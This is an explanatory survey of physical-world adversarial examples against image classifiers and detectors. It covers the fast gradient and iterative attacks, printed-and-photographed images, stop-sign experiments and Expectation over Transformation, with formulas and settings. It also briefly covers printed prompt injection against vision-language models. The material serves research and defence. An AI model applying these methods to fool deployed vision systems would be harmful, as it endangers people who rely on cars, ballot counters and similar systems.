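# Physical-world adversarial examples before the adversarial patch: printed photographs and Expectation over Transformation

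## What is an adversarial example, and why might a camera defeat it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually it is a photograph with an added pattern too faint for a person to notice. An image classifier that recognised the original gives the altered copy a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could produce such a copy for every image they tried.

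Those attacks altered a digital file, but between July 2016 and December 2017 researchers learned to make images and objects that fool a classifier through a camera. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of the photographed images. Anish Athalye and colleagues then introduced Expectation over Transformation, a way of optimising an image or object to fool a classifier across many views, and 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. At the end of 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues published the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that can be placed in any scene to push a classifier towards a chosen label.

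Moving from image files to cameras mattered because an attacker can rarely edit the file. A car, a robot or a phone app takes its own pictures, and an outsider controls only what is in front of the lens. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, produced an image of a stop sign that a classifier read as a yield sign, but they noted that using it against a car would require changing the car's internal image by altering the physical sign. They thought stickers or paint might achieve this.

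### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into a probability for each label in a fixed set. Both the printing and the turtle experiments used Inception v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes the network, which takes an image of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel and outputs 1,000 probabilities. Given a single view of each test image, it ranked the correct label first 78.8% of the time (top-1 accuracy) and in the top five 94.4% of the time (top-5 accuracy).

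The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier like this one it is the cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ with true label $y$ comes to

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the true label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives the true label a probability of 0.01. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x J$, which has one number per pixel value. Slightly raising the values where this number is positive, and slightly lowering those where it is negative, increases the loss.

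The perturbation is the change that the attacker adds to the image. To keep it faint, the attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 2 is under 1% of the range, and a budget of 16 is about 6%. The budget does not limit how many values may change, and the attacks below change nearly all of them.

### What the attacker wants and knows

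An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label. The difference matters on ImageNet because it has many near-duplicate categories. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute, which is easy and fairly harmless.

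A white-box attacker can use the model's weights to compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to the weights and has to rely on transfer, which works because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks of different design and between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, but the rates varied widely. Among their small handwritten-digit classifiers, examples made for one linear model fooled a similar one 87.1% of the time, while examples made for one two-layer network fooled a larger one only 6.6% of the time.

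Papernot and colleagues used this property in a working attack. They sent chosen images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute model using only the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples for the substitute. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), extended the method to other kinds of model, including decision trees, and used only 800 queries to attack commercial systems from Amazon and Google.

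### Three ways to make one

The printing experiment used three white-box attacks. The fast method, or fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make the GoogLeNet classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon, changing pixel values by only the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

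Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is that they add up across many inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. In a linear classifier with that many inputs, an average weight size of 0.0001 and an $\epsilon$ of 2, each change would add only 0.0002 on average, but the sum would rise by about 54. Because such scores enter the probabilities as exponents, a shift of 54 would overwhelm nearly any initial confidence.

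Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift grows with the square root of $n$, which is about 518 here, so the sum moves by roughly 0.1. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, digits so noisy that people could hardly read them still got the correct label about half the time, while adversarial changes with about one-sixteenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero.

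A deep network is not a linear classifier, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the sum to work. The success of a one-step attack is decent evidence for this. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) found in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that this linearity holds only locally, for small changes to the parts of an image where the network recognises an object.

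If the gradient is only a local guide, it makes sense to take a short step and compute it again. That is the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, y_{true})\big)\big\}.$$

The step size α is 1, so each pixel value changes by one level per step. Clipping keeps every value within ε of the original. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 steps for ε = 16.

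The iterative least-likely-class method turns this into a targeted attack. The attacker looks up the label $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and walks towards it:

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, y_{LL})\big)\big\}.$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants a low loss, measured against the wrong label. The least likely label is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a gross error, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane, rather than a confusion between breeds.

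Both iterative attacks are cases of projected gradient descent, a standard procedure for optimising under a constraint: take a gradient step, then project the result back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the general form as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

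where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, θ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and Π the projection. When $S$ is a budget on each pixel value, the projection is just clipping. Mądry and colleagues also started the procedure from many random points inside the budget, 100,000 for each of several images, and the final losses for a given image came out close together. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their networks classified digits and thumbnail-sized pictures, so the evidence for a network like Inception v3 is indirect.

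### How the three compare on digital images

In Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the same three researchers who ran the printing experiment measured these attacks on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with no camera involved. The fast method produced an error rate of 63% to 69% at every budget from 2 to 32. Top-1 accuracy on clean images was about 78%, so even the smallest budget cut it by more than half, and a bigger budget bought little more. The iterative attacks on a normally trained Inception v3 left these accuracies:

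| Attack | Measure | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | top-1 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | top-5 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Iterative least-likely class | top-1 | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely class | top-5 | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

On digital images, the least-likely-class method is the strongest attack at budgets of 4 and above. It takes repeated steps towards the least likely class, and it needs both the repetition and the target. At a budget of 16, a single step towards that class left top-1 accuracy at 29.5%, and repeated steps without a target left it at 25.9%, while combining the two left it under 1%.

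The attacks also produce different textures. The fast method changes every pixel value by the full budget, which gives a coarse pattern. The iterative methods adjust the changes at each step, often use less than the full budget, and produce finer patterns that fit the particular image and network more closely. Kurakin and colleagues found that these patterns transfer less well, which makes one-step examples the better choice against a model whose weights the attacker cannot see. One would also expect a camera to spoil a pattern tuned so closely to exact pixel values.

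### What a printer and a camera do to the pattern

A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can, so it shifts some pixel values and merges others. The camera adds blur from its lens and noise from its sensor. Its pixel grid does not line up with the printed one, and software resamples the picture to the size the classifier expects. Perspective distorts the image unless the camera points squarely at the page, and the room's lighting changes brightness and colour across the sheet. Many phones also compress the photo as a JPEG, which discards fine detail.

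The addition argument suggests why this should weaken the attack. The attack works because hundreds of thousands of small pushes each have the right sign for their position. A slight shift or stretch of the pattern moves many of them to positions where the gradient has the opposite sign, so their sum shrinks towards what random noise would give. The network can still recognize the object, because it learned from photographs showing objects at many positions and sizes.

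Measurements available by early 2016 supported this expectation. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) blurred adversarial digits, which cut a convolutional network's error on them from 100% to 43.8% but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. They concluded that adversarial noise lies mostly in the high frequencies, the fine detail that blur removes. Adding random noise restored the correct classification for fewer images, a little over a third.

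Luo and colleagues' result is more relevant to printed photographs because they worked with ImageNet photographs. They cropped each adversarial image to the object and rescaled it. Top-5 accuracy for AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, rose from 0.5% to 78.0%, almost matching its 78.4% on clean images, and accuracy recovered nearly as well for two other networks. Even a careful photograph of an image involves some cropping and rescaling.

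In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (October 2016), published a few months after the printing experiment, Graese, Rozsa and Boult argued most forcefully that capturing an image can defeat an adversarial example. They printed and scanned an image to see how the process changed it, then simulated those effects on 10,000 adversarial digits, all of which had fooled the network. A shift of one pixel returned 65.3% of them to the correct label, blur 58.6%, noise 28.4%, and all the effects together 79.7%. They concluded that, for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat."

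In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye later used projected gradient descent with a budget of 2 to make Inception v3 label a cat as guacamole. After 100 steps the loss for "guacamole" had fallen to 0.0089, a probability of about 99%, but rotating the image by 22.5 degrees broke the attack.

The case against physical attacks had a gap, because it relied on perturbations only just large enough to fool the network. Luo and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, and Graese and colleagues made their adversarial digits by raising ε only until the label flipped. Such examples sit just over the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance can move them back across it. Luo and colleagues also found that a perturbation about five to eight times as large could still cause an error after cropping. An attacker who used a larger perturbation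 might therefore succeed, but nobody knew how much larger it had to be for a real printer and camera.

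## Do adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed?

Many adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed, if the perturbation is large enough and the camera faces the page directly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using an office printer and a phone. They printed the images that the three attacks produced for Inception v3, without doing anything to help them survive the process. An attacker who accounted for the printer and camera should therefore achieve higher success rates than they did.

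### The print-and-photo experiment

The three researchers printed sheets of paired clean and adversarial images on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed each sheet by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, without carefully controlling the distance or angle. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program locate the page in the photo, correct the perspective and crop out each image at its original size. If the program missed a corner, they discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%. They called the whole process of printing, photographing and cropping the "photo transformation."

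The QR codes helped the attack by bringing the printed pattern nearly back into line with the pixel grid. Alignment matters because a one-pixel shift had stopped most of Graese and colleagues' adversarial digits from fooling the classifier. A camera on a street has no such markers for aligning its images.

For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images. In the average case, they drew the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images for which the network classified the clean version correctly and misclassified the altered version with at least 80% confidence. Prefiltering represents an attacker who can choose which picture to display and tests each one on a copy of the network first.

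They measured the damage with the destruction rate. Among images whose clean version the network classifies correctly and whose adversarial version it does not, this is the share that a transformation returns to the correct label:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\,C(t(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}$$

Here $t$ is the transformation, $C$ is 1 if the network gives the image its true label $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $\overline{C}$ is $1 - C$. The denominator counts the images for which the attack worked on the digital file, and the numerator counts how many of those the network classified correctly after the transformation.

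A low destruction rate can make an attack look more effective than it is. An image counts as surviving if its photo gets any wrong label, even one unrelated to the label the network gave the digital file. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the perturbation, because the network misclassifies some clean photos too. The accuracy on clean photos is therefore an essential baseline. In the prefiltered case, the destruction rate equals the accuracy on adversarial photos, so it can be compared directly with this baseline. If printing removed the whole effect of the perturbation, the two would be equal.

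### What survived

The table gives top-1 accuracy at two of the four budgets, so a low figure for adversarial images means a successful attack.

| Attack | ε | Adversarial files, average | Adversarial photos, average | Clean photos, average | Destruction rate, average | Adversarial photos, prefiltered | Clean photos, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 81.8% |
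| Fast | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% | 32.4% | 81.4% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| Least-likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

With the fast method at ε = 16, printing and photographing the images barely weakened the attack overall. The network's accuracy was about 36% on both the adversarial files and the photos of them, compared with 79.8% on clean photos. The destruction rate of 12.5% corresponds to about six images that regained their correct label, while roughly as many others lost theirs. The attack worked much better when the attacker prefiltered the images, with the network classifying only 5.1% of the adversarial photos correctly, compared with 81.8% of the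 clean ones.

The least-likely-class method was nearly perfect on image files but lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, accuracy rose from 1.0% on files to 60.0% on photos, 11 points below the clean baseline. At ε = 4, accuracy on photos differed from the clean baseline by one point, or about one image. With around 100 images per condition, sampling error is up to 10 points either way. The fast method's effect at ε = 16 is therefore far too large to be explained by sampling error, while the least-likely-class result at ε = 4 is indistinguishable from no attack.

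Even the most effective attack, the fast method at ε = 16, appears weaker when measured by top-5 accuracy. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses for 67.7% of randomly chosen adversarial photos, compared with 91.9% of clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues attributed the reversal to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations, which are fitted to exact pixel values and so are disrupted more by printing and photographing than the fast method's coarser pattern is.

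At all four budgets, prefiltering lowered the fast method's destruction rate but raised that of both iterative methods. For the basic iterative method at ε = 16, the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The researchers were surprised by this difference between the two kinds of attack. Their explanation is that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence by delicately fitting pixel values, so filtering for high confidence selects the patterns least able to survive printing and photographing.

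For the fast method, a confident error may instead mean that the image was already fragile before the attack. Consistent with this, the network misclassified 11% to 23% of clean photos in the fast method's prefiltered sets, against 4% to 11% in the iterative sets. The choice of images probably explains some of the fast method's advantage after prefiltering, but fragility on that scale cannot account for a fall from 81.8% to 5.1%.

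### Which distortions do the damage

To separate the effects of the printer and camera, Kurakin and colleagues applied one digital transformation at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples and under 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% to 90% of the examples from the iterative methods. Examples from the fast method were again the most robust, and those from the least-likely-class method the least.

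This ordering makes sense if the attack depends on the sign of each small change to a pixel. Changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and changing the contrast scales every pixel by the same factor, so both leave the pattern of signs intact. Blur and JPEG compression remove the fine detail that contains this pattern. The tests did not include shifts, rotations or changes of scale, which had also been largely corrected in the photographs using the QR codes.

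The researchers also tried a black-box attack by showing printed images to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that runs a different model from the one they used to make the images. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine as a "washer" but mislabelled adversarial versions. They repeated the demonstration live at the GeekPwn security contest in 2016. The demonstration shows that a printed adversarial example can transfer to another model, but the researchers gave no success rate.

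*Adversarial examples in the physical world* did not measure whether the photographed images kept the label that the attacker wanted. A reader raised this in decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (2016) and guessed that the wrong label probably stayed the same. With the least-likely-class method at ε = 16, this could have happened in at most 40% of the randomly chosen photos, because only that share got any wrong label. Even without an attack, 29% of the clean photos were mislabeled. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an attacker could cause a particular mistake. It also doesn't show what happens when the camera moves, since every photo was close to frontal.

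### The objection from moving cameras

On 12 July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and that a perturbation that works from one of them will fail from most others. If so, a car that took a majority vote over successive video frames would still recognise the sign.

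They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as labelling them. They made adversarial versions of 100 cropped photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because A4 paper is much smaller than a real sign, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. For the fast method, they set ε to 51, about three times the largest value Kurakin and colleagues had used in their printed images, to make the attack more likely to succeed.

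The destruction rate of the iterative attack rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. The researchers then fixed poster-sized signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others.

The 86% is based on a small sample. YOLO detected only 65% of the unaltered printed signs at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. The reported percentages match exactly if Lu and colleagues counted only signs whose unaltered print YOLO had detected at the same distance. In that case, the rate rose from 21 of 65 signs at 0.5 metres to 24 of 28 at 1.5 metres.

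Distance did not always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also used the fast method to make signs that targeted a separate traffic-sign classifier. The detection rate for these signs fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, while the rate for clean signs fell from 67% to 30%. The destruction rate dropped from 70% to 22%, although the second figure appears to be based on nine signs. Lu and colleagues suggested that this perturbation was coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up from further away. The distance at which a perturbation works best seems to depend on how coarse it is.

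The bigger weakness is that none of these attacks was designed to survive a change of view. Each perturbation was computed from a single image at a single scale. The group also conceded that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it went into changing outputs, such as box coordinates, that had nothing to do with recognising a stop sign. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary attacks fail from a moving car, but it doesn't show whether a better attack would also fail. They asked whether anyone could build an example that fools a network from most viewpoints, and Expectation over Transformation was designed to produce such examples.

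By December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers had a partial answer of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, mapped the same pattern onto the sign in every frame, and adjusted the pattern to lower the average "stop sign" score from Faster R-CNN, another detector. They printed three such patterns and stuck them to a real sign.

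Only the most extreme pattern worked well as a physical object. Faster R-CNN detected the sign carrying it in 78 of 209 video frames, and detected an ordinary stop sign nearby in 151 of 205. YOLO, which was not used to make the pattern, detected the altered sign in 105 of the 209 frames. A milder pattern had no useful effect, since Faster R-CNN detected it in 65% of frames and the ordinary sign in 58%. The extreme pattern worked best in front of trees, and failed to prevent detection in 48 of 51 frames when the sign was close and had sky behind it.

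A tiny perturbation hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in a single image file, but the network detected the sign again after the image was shrunk to half its resolution and enlarged back. The same resizing did little to stop the large patterns from working. Lu and colleagues proposed that small perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset, while large ones work because the network recognises them as patterns.

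### Small perturbations on paper since 2017

Later experiments qualify that idea by showing that a small perturbation can survive printing if the attacker takes the printer into account. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) printed the current images at every step of the attack, photographed the page with a phone, cropped the photos and ran them through ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They couldn't compute a gradient through the print-and-photo process, so they calculated the loss from the real photo and then calculated the gradient as if the process had changed nothing. This approximation works tolerably well because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching spot in the photo, and these attacks need only the sign of each change.

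The experiment used 113 printouts of a sheet with six images. ResNet-50 classified five of the six clean photos correctly. After printing, a 12-step attack at ε = 4 optimized only on digital files left three correct, while the version with the printer in the loop left none at ε = 4 and two at ε = 2. Six images are too few for a reliable rate, and each perturbation was tested with the same printer, phone and roughly frontal view used to create it. Still, the result suggests that much of the drop in attack success Kurakin and colleagues saw came from optimizing without the printer, and that ε = 4 can be enough.

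Without such help, the share of attacks that still work after printing varies enormously between models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) altered images of empty ballot bubbles so that a vote-counting classifier would read them as filled in, then printed them on a laser printer and scanned them. At ε = 16, all six of their classifiers misread all 500 altered files. After printing and scanning, a simple linear classifier still misread all of them and a vision transformer called CaiT misread 86.4%, but two convolutional networks misread none.

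Laser printers are a harsh test because they imitate grey with patterns of black dots. Mahmood and colleagues also put a noise-removing network in front of each classifier, which their attack did not account for. They pointed out that an attacker doesn't need a high success rate to change an election. In their example of a race with a 2% margin and many blank votes, misreading one in ten altered blank bubbles would be enough to reverse the result.

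Small perturbations to image files easily disrupt current multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models with a perturbation budget equivalent to about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. At least 93% of the altered images got a description that no longer matched the original. Attempts to make a model describe a different image, chosen by the attacker, succeeded only 2% to 41% of the time. They did not print any of the images, and the ballot results are a reason not to estimate success rates after printing from these figures.

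Two other tests from 2026 did use a camera, but with different kinds of attack. *STROKE* (2026) describes drawing sparse strokes on an image and leaving the rest untouched. This attack succeeded on 99% of image files but on 46% of photographs, even with the phone held 20 centimetres away and without tilt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports placing readable printed text in front of the camera. Although text is far coarser than a faint perturbation, success still fell as the viewing angle increased. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 93% head-on, 69% at 45 degrees and 12% at 60 degrees.

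## How does Expectation over Transformation make an object misread from many angles?

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker simulates many views of an image or object, with random angles, distances and lighting, and adjusts the image or object until a classifier mislabels it in most of those views.

### From a zoomed cat to a printed turtle

On 17 July 2017, five days after Lu and colleagues published their objection, OpenAI replied with *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered photo of a tabby cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the likelier label again. On an image 299 pixels wide, that zoom moves the pixels at the edge by less than a third of a pixel. Athalye then optimised the picture over random rescalings and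 got one that fooled the network at all the chosen scales. Including random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes in the optimisation produced an image that withstood those as well. The post gave no success rates.

On 24 July, Athalye and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI posted the first version of a paper on the method. It dealt with images that keep fooling a classifier under changes such as rescaling. The version of 30 October 2017, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, extended the method to solid objects and introduced the turtle. They presented the final version, under the same title, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2018.

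### Optimising for the average view

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises $\log P(y \mid x')$, where $y$ is the target label. But a classifier behind a camera receives $t(x')$, where $t$ is a transformation such as a rotation followed by some blur. The attacker can't know which transformation will occur, but can write down a distribution $T$ of plausible ones and maximise the average over it:

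$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big].$$

The logarithm gives more weight to the views where the attack is failing. Raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 in one view adds 2.3 to the sum, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 in another adds only 0.1.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because $T$ usually contains infinitely many views. However, the distribution does not depend on $x'$, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of $n$ views gives an estimate:

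$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla \log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \log P(y \mid t_i(x')).$$

At each step, the attacker draws $n$ new transformations, applies each one to the current image $x'$, and uses the chain rule to compute a gradient through each transformation with respect to the pixels of $x'$. The attacker then averages these gradients and changes the image slightly in the resulting direction. Otherwise, the procedure is projected gradient descent, as in an ordinary attack.

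Every transformation must be differentiable, meaning the attacker can calculate how a small change to a pixel of $x'$ changes the view. Rotations and zooms meet this condition because each pixel in the view is a weighted mix of a few original pixels.

Athalye's guide to making adversarial examples gives a small example using the cat that Inception v3 labelled as guacamole. Each step averages the loss over 10 random rotations between −45 and 45 degrees. The attack takes 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 8, compared with 100 steps and a budget of 2 for the ordinary version. The average loss for "guacamole" rose from 0.0035 to 0.0066 between steps 200 and 250, then fell to 0.0023 by the end. Some fluctuation is normal because each step uses different rotations. The network still labelled the cat as guacamole with high confidence at 22.5 degrees, the angle at which the ordinary attack had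 failed.

For their main experiments, Athalye and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on visible change:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[-\log P(y \mid t(x')) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The first term is the loss for the target label. The penalty compares a view of the altered image with the same view of the original, after converting both to LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. It compares views, so a change to the turtle's underside adds to the penalty only when the underside is visible. A larger λ gives a fainter perturbation and a weaker attack. The method sets no hard limit on how much any single pixel can change, so its perturbations can't be compared directly with the per-pixel limits that Kurakin and colleagues used.

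### Why robustness needs a larger perturbation

Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and a classifier's score for the target label is $3a - b$. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. A second view turns the image upside down, which swaps the pixels and makes the score $3b - a$.

| Change to (a, b) | Gain in view one | Gain in view two | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+ε, −ε), best for view one | 4ε | −4ε | 0 |
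| (+ε, +ε), best for the average | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |

An attacker who considers only view one raises $a$ and lowers $b$, which lowers the score in view two by as much as it raises the score in view one. The average of the two scores is $a + b$, so EOT raises both pixels, which adds 2ε to the score in each view. If the score has to rise by 4 before the label changes, the attack on view one alone needs an ε of 1, while EOT needs an ε of 2 to change the label in both views.

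The change that works in both views is also the smoother one, since it changes both pixels in the same direction. In a real image, small shifts and rotations move pixels onto their neighbours' positions, so fine alternating detail should cancel out and broader patterns should survive. The fast method's coarse patterns survived printing better than the finely fitted ones for a similar reason.

Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A perturbation that works under rotations of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that works under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Solid objects also generally need larger perturbations than flat images.

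If $T$ is too wide, no perturbation works. Suppose the target score in the two-pixel example were $a - b$. Swapping the pixels would reverse its sign, so the average gain would be zero for any perturbation. Athalye and colleagues gave the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases the attacker's changes.

### From flat images to solid objects

To attack a solid object, the researchers kept its shape and changed only its texture, the flat image that gives a 3D model its colour. The transformation $t$ includes wrapping the texture around the model, turning the model to a random angle and rendering the result as a picture.

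Differentiating through a full 3D renderer is difficult, but EOT needs only the gradient with respect to the texture. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel in the picture shows a fixed spot on the object's surface, and its colour is a weighted mix of nearby texture pixels. The whole rendering is therefore linear in the texture:

$$t(x) = Mx + b.$$

Here $x$ is the texture written as a list of numbers, $b$ is the background, and $M$ is a mostly zero matrix that records which texture pixels contribute to each pixel of the picture. Athalye and colleagues computed $M$ with a standard renderer. The gradient for the texture is $M^\top$ multiplied by the gradient for the picture, which sends each picture pixel's gradient back to the texture pixels that coloured it. Turning the object changes $M$ in a complicated way, but the attacker recomputes $M$ for each sampled pose and doesn't have to differentiate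 with respect to the angle.

For the printed objects, $T$ also had to cover lighting, camera noise and printing errors. It allowed any rotation and a range of solid background colours. It multiplied brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and separately scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 to imitate printing errors. It added random noise and shifted the brightness and colour values up or down. The 3D printer's colour accuracy varied between prints, so a single correction would not have been enough. Treating the error as random let the researchers search for a texture that would work despite it.

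### How often it worked

Athalye and colleagues measured adversariality, the share of views that the classifier labels as the attacker's target. This is a stricter test than the destruction rate, which accepts any wrong label.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested the method on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each with a randomly chosen target class. The transformations were rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, brightness changes and noise. Inception v3 classified an average of 96.4% of 1,000 random views of each adversarial image as the target class, and 80.1% for the least successful image. It gave the correct label in 0.9% of views, compared with 70.0% for the original images.

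Solid objects were harder to make adversarial than flat images. In the October experiment, which used five 3D models with 20 random targets each, mean adversariality in simulation was 84.0%. In the final version, which has 200 simulated objects, the mean was 83.4%. Results also varied much more than for flat images. Some of the October objects fooled the network in all 100 sampled views, while at least one never produced its target label.

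The researchers then chose target labels at random for two objects, 3D-printed the objects in colour, and took 100 photos of each. For the turtle, they counted any of ImageNet's five turtle categories as correct. Inception v3 had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects in every photo.

| Printed object | Target label | Labelled as target | Another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
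| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the network often labelled the baseball as coffee or a bakery. The perturbation seems to have raised the network's scores for a group of related labels, and the exact target scored highest in most views.

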